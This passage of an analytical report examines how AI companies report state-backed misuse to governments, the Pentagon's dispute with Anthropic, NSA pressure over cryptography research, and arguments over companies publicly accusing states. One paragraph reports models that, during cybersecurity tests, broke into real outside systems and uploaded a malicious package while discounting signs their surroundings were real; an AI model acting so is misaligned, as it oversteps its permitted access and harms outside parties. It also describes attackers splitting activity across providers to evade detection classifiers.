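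Instead of suing for defamation, BBS might do better to use a less familiar American law that lets a federal court order a company in its district to provide evidence for a foreign legal proceeding, including a criminal investigation that has not yet led to charges. BBS could ask a federal court in San Francisco to order Anthropic to hand over the account's registration and payment records for the complaint BBS had promised to make in Turkey. Those records might show whether a current employee, a former associate or a stranger had opened the account. The court could refuse, and Anthropic could object that the request would expose its methods or another person's data. A federal privacy law may also prevent Anthropic from giving BBS the conversations, but it protects basic account records less.

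Malaysia can use its treaty with the United States on legal assistance in criminal matters, which dates from 2009. Its authorities would send a request to the US Justice Department, which could ask an American court to order Anthropic to produce the records. But the treaty is for criminal matters, and MCMC planned to read Anthropic's answer before deciding on legal action, so it may have to open a criminal investigation first. The United States can also refuse a request it considers political, which gives some protection to a government's critics.

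A review group appointed by President Obama estimated in 2013 that treaty requests took about ten months on average. At that pace, a request sent on the day of MCMC's first statement would have produced records in July 2027. Malaysia's next general election is due by early 2028 and could come sooner, so even a successful request might not answer the question before people vote.

The people an operation targeted also need redress. European data protection law generally lets people ask a company what personal data it holds about them, so the members of the European Parliament on whom the Emirati operation kept files could ask Anthropic, though it could refuse to release details that would harm someone else. Anthropic did not publicly identify the Malaysian opposition politician in the dossiers, who may not know what the operators wrote.

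Parliamentary questions in Malaysia established that MCMC was waiting, but they could not make Anthropic answer. In Britain, on an unrelated matter, a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the full text of a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic declined because the redacted passages might help other AI developers. In a letter of 4 December, the committee's chair accepted this as a reason not to publish the passages, but asked for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

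Byrne's distinction is useful for the Malaysian case because a good reason to keep evidence from the public may not justify keeping it from everyone. Anthropic already shares intelligence privately with authorities and other companies. But confidentiality protects the people in the files only if the recipient does not want to use the files against them. A parliamentary committee that includes opposition members might therefore be a safer recipient than MCMC, as long as Anthropic first removed the voter records and dossiers.

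## 2026: what the companies give the American state and what they refuse

According to the Malaysian government, Anthropic had still not answered the country's regulator in late November. AI companies tend to contact American authorities much sooner. Anthropic passed information about GTG-1002 to the authorities while it was still banning the hackers' accounts. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about weaknesses in internet encryption before telling the public. But Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms for using Claude and declined to show the San Francisco police a user's messages. American law leaves many of these choices to the companies.

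### How findings reach the authorities

No federal law specifically requires an AI company to report the foreign hackers it finds among its users. The company can volunteer what it knows, or a court can order it to hand over records. The rules depend on what the company shares.

| What the company shares | Main law | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Technical traces, such as the address of a hacker's server | Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Shields the company from lawsuits over sharing them |
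| A user's conversations, voluntarily | Stored Communications Act, if it covers chatbots | Forbids disclosure, with exceptions such as a danger to life or a threat to the company's own property |
| A user's conversations, on demand | The same act and the Fourth Amendment | Generally requires a warrant |
| A discovery the company made with its own model | No specific law | Leaves the company largely free to choose whom to tell |

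The 2015 act protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share indicators of a cyber threat with the federal government or each other, as Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains. Without the antitrust protection, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could face a lawsuit for regularly discussing their customers with each other, because they are competitors. Before sharing, a company must remove personal details that it knows have nothing to do with the threat.

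These protections may soon end. The act expired at the end of September 2025 and lapsed during a government shutdown. Short extensions in temporary funding laws have since kept it in force, and the latest runs to 11 December 2026, according to *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026). In November, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that banks, utilities and other industries had asked Congress to extend the protections through 2035 in the annual defence bill.

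Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked a long renewal. He wants an amendment that would make it illegal for the government to press social media companies to restrict speech, for example by "sending the FBI to Twitter headquarters". Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that the uncertainty had not changed sharing much, though it might have discouraged newcomers. But short extensions had mostly kept the protections in force during the year he described, so a complete lapse could do more damage.

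Congress wrote the act with hacking in mind, and excluded conduct that only breaks a consumer service's terms. The address of a server that controls malware clearly qualifies as an indicator, but a list of fake accounts praising a Kenyan minister probably does not. Distillation is harder to classify, because the companies' main complaint is that it breaks their terms of service. Daniel thought the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to share, but would "absolutely" add distillation to them.

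### When a company's search becomes the government's

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires the government to get a warrant before it searches someone's private papers, but it does not restrict private companies. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a delivery company had opened a damaged package, found white powder and called federal agents. The Supreme Court ruled that the agents needed no warrant to look again at what the employees had already seen.

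An AI company could be in much the same position. Suppose Anthropic's classifier flags a user in Ohio, and one of its investigators reads a conversation in which the user plans to break into a water utility and gives it to the FBI. The FBI can read that conversation without a warrant, because Anthropic searched its own service for its own reasons. If agents also want the user's other conversations, which nobody at Anthropic has read, they will normally need a warrant.

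The answer changes if the company acts as the government's agent. Courts look at whether officials encouraged or took part in the search, and whether the company had its own reasons for it. Suppose the FBI sends Anthropic the names of 40 Americans and asks it to search those people's conversations for plans to attend a protest. Anthropic has no reason of its own to look, but does so as a favour. Its staff are probably doing the FBI's search, which needs a warrant even though no FBI employee touched the records. If prosecutors later used the conversations at trial, the judge could exclude that evidence.

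A tip falls between these examples. If the NSA tells OpenAI that certain accounts belong to Russian hackers, OpenAI has good reasons of its own to check and ban them. In 2022 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled that Yahoo and Facebook had not acted as government agents when they investigated a customer who was arranging to abuse children. The court's reason was that the companies themselves wanted such people off their services. The question would be harder if an agency sent lists every week and told the company what to look for.

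In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the same court ruled that a government agent had needed a warrant to open images that Google's software had matched to known pictures of child abuse. No Google employee had opened these particular files before the agent did, and opening them revealed more than the software had. Police might likewise need a warrant to read a conversation if an AI company's investigator had read only a model's summary of it.

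The private search rule does little for most people AI companies accuse of working for foreign states. The Fourth Amendment generally does not protect foreigners outside the United States, and its usual remedy is to keep evidence out of a criminal trial. That remedy does not help someone who only loses an account or is described in a threat report. The rule mainly protects Americans who face prosecution, and only if they find out how the evidence reached the police.

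### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company loosened its usual terms for national security work, but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) bases its account of the dispute on a later court opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk", and on 6 March the department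 ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

A good deal of surveillance is lawful. American agencies can buy people's location records from commercial brokers without a warrant, and a capable model could combine those records with other data to profile millions of Americans. The Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause would allow this if no law forbade it, while Anthropic's would not. On the other hand, the Pentagon's clause leaves the limits to politicians, whom voters can remove, rather than to a company over which voters have no such power.

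The Pentagon had used two separate legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that the department had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. But on 25 September the appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). That designation relied on a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not perform national security tasks that the department considered authorised.

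Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract, which a saboteur wouldn't normally do. The Pentagon still had some reason to worry, because a developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, and a customer can't easily inspect the model to find out which ones. Anthropic would also have had a motive to build its restrictions into Claude, since the department no longer wanted them in the contract.

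On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the judges for relying on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words indicated that it had different threats in mind.

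The request was still pending on 20 November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and American appeals courts grant very few such requests.

Anthropic used its power as a supplier to refuse a customer, and suffered considerably for it. This is the best available evidence that an AI company will resist its own government. But the refusal did not prevent the Pentagon from using another company's model for surveillance, and the disputed clause protected only Americans. Anthropic had also relaxed other terms for national security customers, so the rules it offers American agencies may differ from those it enforces against Chinese police contractors.

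Anthropic also had more procedural protection in this dispute than most of the people AI companies accuse. It could put its case to judges in two courts. It complained that Hegseth had skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required, but no law gave Alibaba or BBS either one before Anthropic named them. A government label that makes a company lose its contracts does more immediate harm than a threat report, but Anthropic's argument for hearing the accused first would also apply to its own reports.

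Relations may have improved since then. Boguslaw reported in the magazine *The American Prospect* that Anthropic was hiring for "national security sales" positions and wanted to restart its military contracts.

### Who may use the strongest models

AI companies also decide who may use their most capable models. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not sell Claude Mythos Preview to the general public because the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to selected organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so they could fix flaws before attackers found them. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme relaxes some restrictions for security professionals it has vetted.

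A short list of users is easier to watch than the public. Suppose 10,000 approved people use a model and one of them is a spy. A classifier that wrongly flags one innocent user in 1,000 would produce about ten false alarms, and staff could investigate them all. The real number would be higher, because many approved users would be security professionals whose ordinary work looks like hacking. If the classifier flagged one innocent user in ten, staff would have to review about 1,000 innocent people.

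The list also affects who is safe. A bank with access can find weaknesses in its own systems months before a competitor without access can do the same. A hospital in a poor country may have to wait until an American company decides that the hospital's software is important enough. Organisations left off the list generally have no legal right to be added or to be told why they were left off.

The companies may not have the final say. VandeHei (2026) reported in an Axios column, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. VandeHei wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime", but did not name the models or say what legal power the administration had used.

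If VandeHei is right, the government already has considerable influence over who gets the strongest models. That could protect the public, since the NSA knows more about hacking than almost anyone. But the NSA also breaks into foreign computers, so it benefits when other countries can't get a model that is good at this. Outsiders can't tell whether the agency held back a model because it was dangerous or because it was useful. A company could challenge a formal order in court, but a judge would have much less to review if the request were informal.

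### The weaknesses in encryption

The NSA's two jobs conflicted more sharply over encryption. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

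Encryption relies on mathematical problems that should take an attacker far too long to solve. A weakness is a way to solve one with less work than experts expected, though it may still take too much to be practical. Anthropic and OpenAI did not name the affected methods. They wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the official US post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies planned to move their systems to these standards by mid-2027.

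VandeHei gave a more worrying account, in which the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. This doesn't contradict the joint statement, since a threat can be serious without being immediate.

News of the discoveries came out in stages:

- **Summer.** AI companies and the administration began discussing the problem privately, according to VandeHei.
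- **October and November.** Anthropic put its cryptography research on hold in October and Google largely stopped its own in November, according to the Reuters sources cited by Faisal (2026), in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*.
- **2 December.** The NSA urged organisations to speed up their encryption upgrades and cited private disclosures from AI companies. Eight technology companies supported the call. The same day, the NSA and two other government bodies denied that there was an "immediate and widespread threat".
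- **3 December.** The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research weeks earlier. As Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, recounted, the agency wanted them to leave any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with it.
- **5 December.** OpenAI and Anthropic published their statement, and the White House promoted it.

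The reports differ on whether the companies complied. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all of them had paused, while *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all had. The joint statement did not mention the request, but it cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries, which suggests the companies had doubts about a long pause.

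There were good reasons to tell the government before the public. A researcher who finds a flaw in one company's software normally warns that company first and gives it time to fix the flaw. A mathematical method that banks, hospitals and governments all use has no owner to warn, so somebody has to coordinate the repairs, and American agencies can reach many organisations at once.

However, the NSA both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones. Between the companies' first reports and the warning on 2 December, it knew about weaknesses that were unknown to most people relying on the encryption. There is no public evidence that it exploited them, but the companies had given one country's spies advance knowledge, and the joint statement did not mention telling any other government. The NSA is also part of the Pentagon, so one part of the department was relying on Anthropic's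 discoveries while another was removing the company's products as a security risk.

No law specifically required the companies to report the weaknesses. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, instead referred to commitments in "the historic White House Accord" (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). Six companies had signed the accord in September, and its commitments are voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

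The arrangement may soon become less voluntary. By 6 December the NSA was considering wide restrictions on AI cryptography research, according to two people cited in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Under two of the possible rules, described in The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, people doing sensitive work would need security clearances, and AI companies would have to make it harder for their customers to find weaknesses in encryption. Constantin reported that the NSA might also see findings first.

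These rules would make the companies much more like a branch of the security services. The government normally gives clearances only to American citizens, so the rules would exclude many of the companies' researchers. Those who had clearances would also be less free to tell outsiders what they knew. To block customers from cryptographic work, the companies would have to recognise it, and if the NSA told them to search conversations for it, a court might decide that they were searching on the government's behalf. University cryptographers, who look for weaknesses so that others can fix them, would be among the first people flagged.

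So far, hardly anyone outside the government and the companies has been able to review these decisions. The congressional intelligence committees oversee the NSA and could question it in private. A court would have little to rule on while the NSA only makes requests, but a company or researcher could challenge a binding rule.

### A call to the San Francisco police

In 2025, Anthropic reported a Claude user to the San Francisco police. The man had told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and had Amodei "in his sights". Anthropic told the police that he "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic", but refused to show them the messages, citing internal policy. The police did not arrest him. He later told The San Francisco Standard, which broke the story in 2026, that he had been joking.

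Anthropic was right to take the threat seriously. Staff couldn't know that the man was joking, and a company that ignored such a message before a shooting would deserve serious criticism. Anthropic's decision to withhold the messages is harder to defend. Federal law lets a provider disclose conversations if it believes in good faith that somebody's life is in danger, so Anthropic could probably have shared the relevant ones. Without them, the police had to rely on the company's summary. The summary was more alarming than the quoted message about one executive, though the rest of the conversation may have justified it.

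The refusal protected the man's privacy to some extent. The police could still have asked a judge for a warrant, and the judge could have limited what they saw. But because the police had to rely on a summary, they had less chance to notice that a remark was a joke. Readers of Anthropic's threat reports also have to rely on its summary.

Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, had some sympathy for the company. He pointed out that AI companies "face significant liability" if they fail to report a user who then commits a crime, according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*. But a company seldom pays anything if it sends the police to an innocent person's door. Goldman expected this imbalance to lead companies to report people who should not be targets, especially as the companies become more unpopular.

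In this case Anthropic gave the police information about a threat that they had ordinary powers to investigate, and the company was also the potential victim. The police could decide not to act on the report. A judge would have examined the evidence only if the police had asked for a warrant or prosecutors had brought charges. The man had no formal way to challenge what Anthropic had told the police about him.

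### Watching activists

The San Francisco case involved two kinds of work that companies usually give to different people. Jacob Klein's threat intelligence team investigates the misuse of Claude, so it can examine users' conversations. Anthropic also has a Global Safety, Intelligence and Security team, which protects its employees and mainly watches for threats outside its products. The published accounts do not explain which team called the police or how the man's messages reached it.

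Boguslaw, who investigated the protective work, found that an Anthropic job advertisement sought a specialist to "identify, assess, track, and investigate global threats", and listed activism alongside terrorism, crime and foreign states that target AI companies. The job paid $180,000 to $230,000. In a podcast, an Anthropic security manager said that Samdesk, which sells alerts about unfolding events, had once given an hour's warning that a protest would start early, and that Anthropic then took an executive into a hotel through a service entrance.

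That example is fairly harmless. Protesters announce their plans because they want people to know, and avoiding a crowd does not stop anyone from protesting. Anthropic's "person-of-interest process" is more serious. The company told The Wall Street Journal in July that it used this process to follow "concerning behavior over time" and notice when it was getting worse. According to the newspaper, Anthropic had already been tracking several of the people involved in incidents it reported to the police.

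Boguslaw calls this a "pre-crime" approach, a term from science fiction about arresting people for murders they have not yet committed. In the passages Boguslaw quoted, Anthropic's staff talked about "predictive and preventative" work, a common goal of corporate security teams, and did not use the term "pre-crime". Common Dreams went further and described a system "aimed at tracking activists" who oppose advanced AI. Boguslaw's evidence shows that Anthropic monitors protests and keeps track of people who worry it, but it doesn't show how many of them are peaceful activists. Anthropic did not respond to Boguslaw's request for comment.

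There is still good reason to worry about the list, because "concerning behavior over time" might describe both a stalker who sends threats and a campaigner who attends every protest outside Anthropic's office. The company decides which of them to list, and neither is likely to find out. Outsiders can question Anthropic's published threat reports, but nobody outside the company routinely reviews its private files on people. California's privacy law lets residents ask many companies what personal information they hold, with exceptions, but people who don't know a file exists seldom ask about it.

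The danger would be much greater if the protective team could search Claude conversations. An organiser might ask Claude to help write a speech against Anthropic, plan a march or find a lawyer in case of arrest. Staff worried about the march could then read the organiser's plans, and even anything the organiser had told the lawyer and pasted into Claude. There is no public evidence that Anthropic's protective team has done this. The company could reassure its critics by saying when, if ever, that team may see a conversation, who has to approve it, and whether a planned protest is ever a sufficient reason.

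## Late 2026: the arguments over legitimacy and the proposals to regulate the role

No American statute assigns AI companies the job of accusing foreign governments or forbids them from doing it. Whether they should is therefore largely a matter of debate, which has mostly taken place piecemeal in threat reports, law reviews and denials by the accused.

### The case for the companies

A defender of the practice could argue as follows:

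1. Only the company that runs a model can see what its users ask the model to do.
2. Waiting for a court or a government to act gives attackers time to do more harm.
3. The company owns the service and may decide who uses it.
4. Publishing what the company learns helps others defend themselves.

The company should therefore look for state-backed users, close their accounts and publish what it finds.

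The company is nearly the only party that can see the activity. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, a survey of the evidence on AI-enabled hacking, ranks the companies' logs as the clearest and most detailed source. It also gives two exceptions. The firm Gambit Security got into an attacker's private servers and found the instructions and project files the attacker had used with Claude Code. Check Point Research watched another attacker's infrastructure and reconstructed how AI had helped build the VoidLink malware. But investigators can seldom count on such access.

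The point about delay is also strong. *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts With Knowing They’re Happening* (Egan and Nie, 2026) cites an average of eight months for an organisation to identify and contain a data breach. In one of Anthropic's examples from GTG-1002, Claude found a weakness and used it to break in within four hours.

Owning a model entitles an AI company to ban a user who misuses it, but doesn't qualify the company to announce which government the user works for. Others don't always need that information to defend themselves, since a network administrator can block a hacker's server without knowing who pays the hacker. It does help some victims, though. A drone maker that learns Russian intelligence stole its designs should expect another attempt, whereas an ordinary thief might move on.

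The companies also can't rely much on shaming states. Finnemore and Hollis write in *Beyond Naming and Shaming* that states accused of bad behaviour in cyberspace uniformly deny it or decline to comment, and don't change what they do.

### The case against

Critics can put together an argument of their own:

1. Nobody outside the company authorised it to accuse governments.
2. The company keeps most of its evidence secret.
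3. It chooses which cases the public hears about.
4. An accusation can damage relations between countries, and the company does not answer for the damage.

On this view, the company should leave accusations to governments or accept outside control.

The worry about foreign relations has some support. Levite, Lu and colleagues (2022), in a joint American and Chinese study, warned that the two countries' different understandings of public attribution were increasingly harming their relations. After Anthropic blamed China for GTG-1002, members of Congress cited the accusation to criticize a sale of chips. If China had retaliated by restricting exports of rare earths, carmakers would have suffered much more than Anthropic.

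However, governments are not obviously better accusers. In 2015, hackers stole the personnel records of millions of American officials. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, said "You have to kind of salute the Chinese", and added that the United States would have done the same if it could. Eichensehr cites the remark to show why governments hesitate to accuse others of things they do themselves. An American official might have kept quiet about the Emirati influence operation to protect relations with a partner, and that would also have been a foreign policy decision.

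The two arguments conflict less than they appear to, because the case for the companies mostly supports closing accounts and sending technical warnings, while the case against them mostly concerns public accusations. Someone could accept much of both by letting companies ban users quickly but expecting much more of them before they name a state.

### Authority, and the idea of a neutral company

Anthropic has said that it publishes because of "a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse of our services", as CyberScoop reported. This self-assigned duty explains the company's motive but doesn't give it a mandate. Newspapers and Citizen Lab also accuse governments without a mandate, and few people think they need one. But a newspaper cannot read an accused person's messages at will or cut off their access to a tool they rely on. An AI company can search, punish and accuse, three powers that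 legal systems usually try to divide among different bodies.

Eichensehr's "Digital Switzerlands" offers neutrality as one possible basis for such authority. A neutral company does for the US government only what it would do for any government. The idea suits companies that sell abroad. Google's parent company, for example, earned only 47% of its revenue in the United States in 2017. Apple used similar reasoning when it fought an order to help the FBI unlock the iPhone of a gunman in San Bernardino, California, arguing that other governments would soon demand the same help.

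The leading American AI companies don't meet this test. Anthropic blocks access from China, and both it and OpenAI told the US government about weaknesses in encryption before telling the public. The surveillance clause that Anthropic defended against the Pentagon protected only Americans. Under the law of neutrality, a neutral country that closes its communications to one side in a war must also close them to the other. By that standard, an AI company that blocks China and sells to American intelligence agencies has taken a side. It may have good reasons, but it can't also claim the trust given to a neutral party.

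A reviewer of Eichensehr's article, writing in the online legal journal Jotwell, called Microsoft's original claim of neutrality "primitive and laughable" on its face, but found the comparison with countries useful because sometimes only a powerful regulator can check another. The reviewer also considered and rejected the reading that Eichensehr was defending the power of big technology companies as the best arrangement available.

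Eichensehr borrows the idea of mutual checks from James Madison, who argued that Americans would be safer with both state and federal governments because each would control the other. The idea applies when Apple resists the FBI on a customer's behalf, but not when an AI company investigates a customer and gives the results to the FBI, because the customer faces the company and the government at once. Eichensehr acknowledges that companies have colluded with governments in the past and could easily do so again.

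Eichensehr also asks whether powerful companies should observe the values that people expect of democratic governments, including accountability, transparency, due process and privacy. Earlier scholars had argued that private firms should do so when they perform public functions. Eichensehr was unsure whether shielding users from governments was a public function, and suggested that a company's power might be reason enough. The earlier scholars' argument is sufficient for attribution, because accusing a foreign government resembles foreign policy, which Eichensehr had already listed as a public function.

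### Competence, and the companies' own break-ins

The companies have had security failures of their own. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had given the models internet access. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. CNN (August 2026) and The Indian Express (September 2026) reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar break-ins by their models.

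These incidents also matter for attribution. A victim who saw an AI agent moving through its network at machine speed might reasonably have suspected a foreign state. Anthropic could use its records to correct that mistake, but it also had the most to lose by doing so. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed the incidents, but the victims still depended on the company responsible to tell them what had happened.

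In September 2026, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reported that researchers at Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had used Claude to break into OpenAI.

In early December, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were highly vulnerable to state hackers. Two people familiar with the matter said security reviews had placed both companies at or just below the third of five levels on a scale written by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The scale measures how well a company protects its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A company at level three can keep out criminal gangs but cannot reliably stop skilled hackers who work for a government (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

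Anthropic had already conceded much of this in its August risk report, which, according to Mehta (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, described the company's security as insufficient against sophisticated insiders and government-backed hackers using advanced techniques. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies, said that better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks and restricting what employees can access. Either measure could slow work on new models. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

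A company that protects its model weights poorly may still be good at identifying hackers, because these are different skills. But a foreign intelligence service inside Anthropic's network might read the investigators' files and learn which of its own accounts they were watching. It might also find the profiles of dissidents that other spies had compiled with Claude. The RAND ratings don't cover those files, which are much smaller than a model's weights and so could be easier to copy unnoticed. An accused government could also claim that an intruder had altered the records, and a company with known security weaknesses would find this harder to refute.

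The best measure of the companies' competence would be how often their attributions turn out to be right. Nobody can calculate that, because so few attributions have been independently confirmed or refuted.

### Impartiality

Nearly all the state-backed cases that AI companies publish concern America's adversaries. In July 2026, *Anthropic AI controversy raises cyber trust concerns* (Tarre, 2026) described another reason for doubt, reports that Claude contained hidden markers aimed at Chinese users. A company might legitimately use such markers to catch distillation, but looking harder at one nationality would skew its published cases further.

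Eichensehr proposes addressing bias among accusers by having many of them. No single accuser has to be impartial, because different accusers cover different governments and persuade different audiences. A Chinese security firm might help expose a Russian operation, and a former American intelligence official might help expose a North Korean one, though neither would help expose an operation by their own country.

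This works less well for AI companies, because a rival can't search Anthropic's records for the cases that Anthropic left out. More accusers would still help if they came from other countries. A French AI company publishing its own findings might expose American or British users whom American companies had missed or preferred not to discuss, though it would have its own reasons to overlook French users.

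### Evidence that others can check

In *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution*, Eichensehr (2020) proposed that international law require a government that publicly accuses another of a cyberattack to provide enough evidence for others to cross-check or corroborate the accusation. The rule would bind only states, but Eichensehr thought private accusers should follow it too, and that many already did.

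The governments of the United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands have resisted such a duty because they regard public attribution as a political decision. A paper from NATO's cyber defence centre, republished in ComplexDiscovery's *Who Did It?*, noted that states had avoided saying how much evidence an attribution needs, and it proposed standards of proof. Those standards cover how sure an accuser should be, while Eichensehr's rule covers what the accuser should show others, so a company could meet one without meeting the other.

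The rule makes the accuser's reputation less important, since readers can test the claim themselves. After the FBI blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, a security firm called Norse claimed to have evidence that an insider was responsible. The FBI heard Norse's case and kept its conclusion, but the challenge led it to release more of its reasons later.

Anthropic's public report on GTG-1002 would have failed Eichensehr's test. Anthropic's September 2026 account of Russian espionage against Ukraine comes closer to passing, because it includes indicators that other firms can compare with their own records. OpenAI's report on the fake institute in Israel lets readers check the deception, but they can't tell who ran it.

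The rule is harder to apply to AI companies than to security firms. Eichensehr had in mind attacks that leave traces on victims' computers, where several investigators may find them. An AI company may hold the only copy of the evidence, in conversations it has good reasons to keep private.

A company can still release facts that don't come from the conversations, such as the dates of an operation or the number of accounts involved. It can also let a trusted outsider examine the rest. If neither is possible, it can describe the operation and the defences against it without naming a government, as Google did in November. If the company is right about the culprit, the public doesn't learn who was responsible, but defenders still get most of what they need.

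In 2019, Eichensehr warned governments of a "cyber-CSI effect", named after the television series said to give jurors unrealistic expectations of forensic evidence. Detailed reports by security firms might lead the public to expect more proof than governments wanted to disclose. AI companies could instead lower those expectations. Congress repeated the GTG-1002 attribution when almost no evidence for it was public, and a government that wants to accuse a rival on thin evidence could cite that as a precedent.

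### Redress

Technology companies have previously created procedures for people who object to their decisions. When European law let people ask search engines to remove results about them, Google and Microsoft set up forms and criteria for weighing privacy against the public's interest in the information. Social networks let users appeal when their posts are deleted. Eichensehr sees both as steps towards due process. Anthropic could offer a similar procedure to companies and people it plans to name in a threat report.

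A right of reply would be an easy first step. Reporters usually put an accusation to the accused before they publish it. Anthropic could send its main findings to a company such as BBS a week before publication and publish the reply with them. If an innocent company knew that a former employee had kept a password, it could say so before the accusation spread.

Advance notice could let a guilty operator wipe servers that other investigators want to examine. But once the AI company has banned the accounts and saved its own records, it has less to lose by waiting a week. It should still warn victims immediately. A right of reply would do little for a foreign intelligence service, which would probably deny everything, but private companies and individuals have more to gain from it.

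### Whether the power will grow or shrink

AI companies have power over state-backed users because they can see what those users are doing and can deny them the model. Both abilities depend largely on how much better the companies' closed models are than the open-weight models anyone can run.

If a closed model is far better at finding software flaws, a spy agency must either use it where the company can observe its work or settle for a weaker model. The company then learns more, and losing access does the agency more harm. If an open-weight model is almost as good, the agency can download it and its work will no longer appear in the company's records. Egan and Nie wrote in February 2026 that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones. They also cited American government tests in which one DeepSeek model was 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow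 malicious instructions.

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* expects attackers to leave the companies' services under any of three conditions:

- Open-weight models become about as cost-effective as closed ones.
- Safeguards on closed models become too strict for attackers to work with.
- Most attacks succeed without the most capable models.

The condition about safeguards creates a dilemma for the companies, because each improvement stops some attacks but also gives the attackers a reason to go where nobody can watch them. A company that cared only about gathering intelligence would let suspected spies continue, as police sometimes do with a drug dealer whose supplier they want to identify. That would harm the people whose computers the spies broke into in the meantime.

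Published cases may therefore become a poor guide to the amount of misuse. Suppose that 80 of 100 state-backed groups use closed models, and the companies catch half of them, or 40. Then 40 of the 80 move to open-weight models, and the companies improve enough to catch three quarters of the 40 still using closed models, or 30. The companies could truthfully announce better detection and fewer cases, although the number of undetected groups had risen from 60 to 70.

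Attackers can also hide by dividing their work among several companies. Suppose a user has a 1% chance of belonging to a state-backed group and leaves six independent clues, each three times as likely to come from such a group as from anyone else. A company that sees all six should raise its estimate to 88%. If the user spreads the clues evenly across three companies, each sees two and should raise its estimate to only 8%. All three might reasonably leave the user alone, though together they have enough evidence to investigate.

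Stolen weights would be worse still, because the thief could run one of the strongest models without any company monitoring its use. The security ratings reported in December are therefore also relevant to how long the companies will be able to observe attackers.

On 12 June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) recounts that Anthropic disputed the decision and restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement. A company therefore only partly controls who can use its strongest model, because a government can withhold it from everyone, including paying customers.

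### Who would see the evidence

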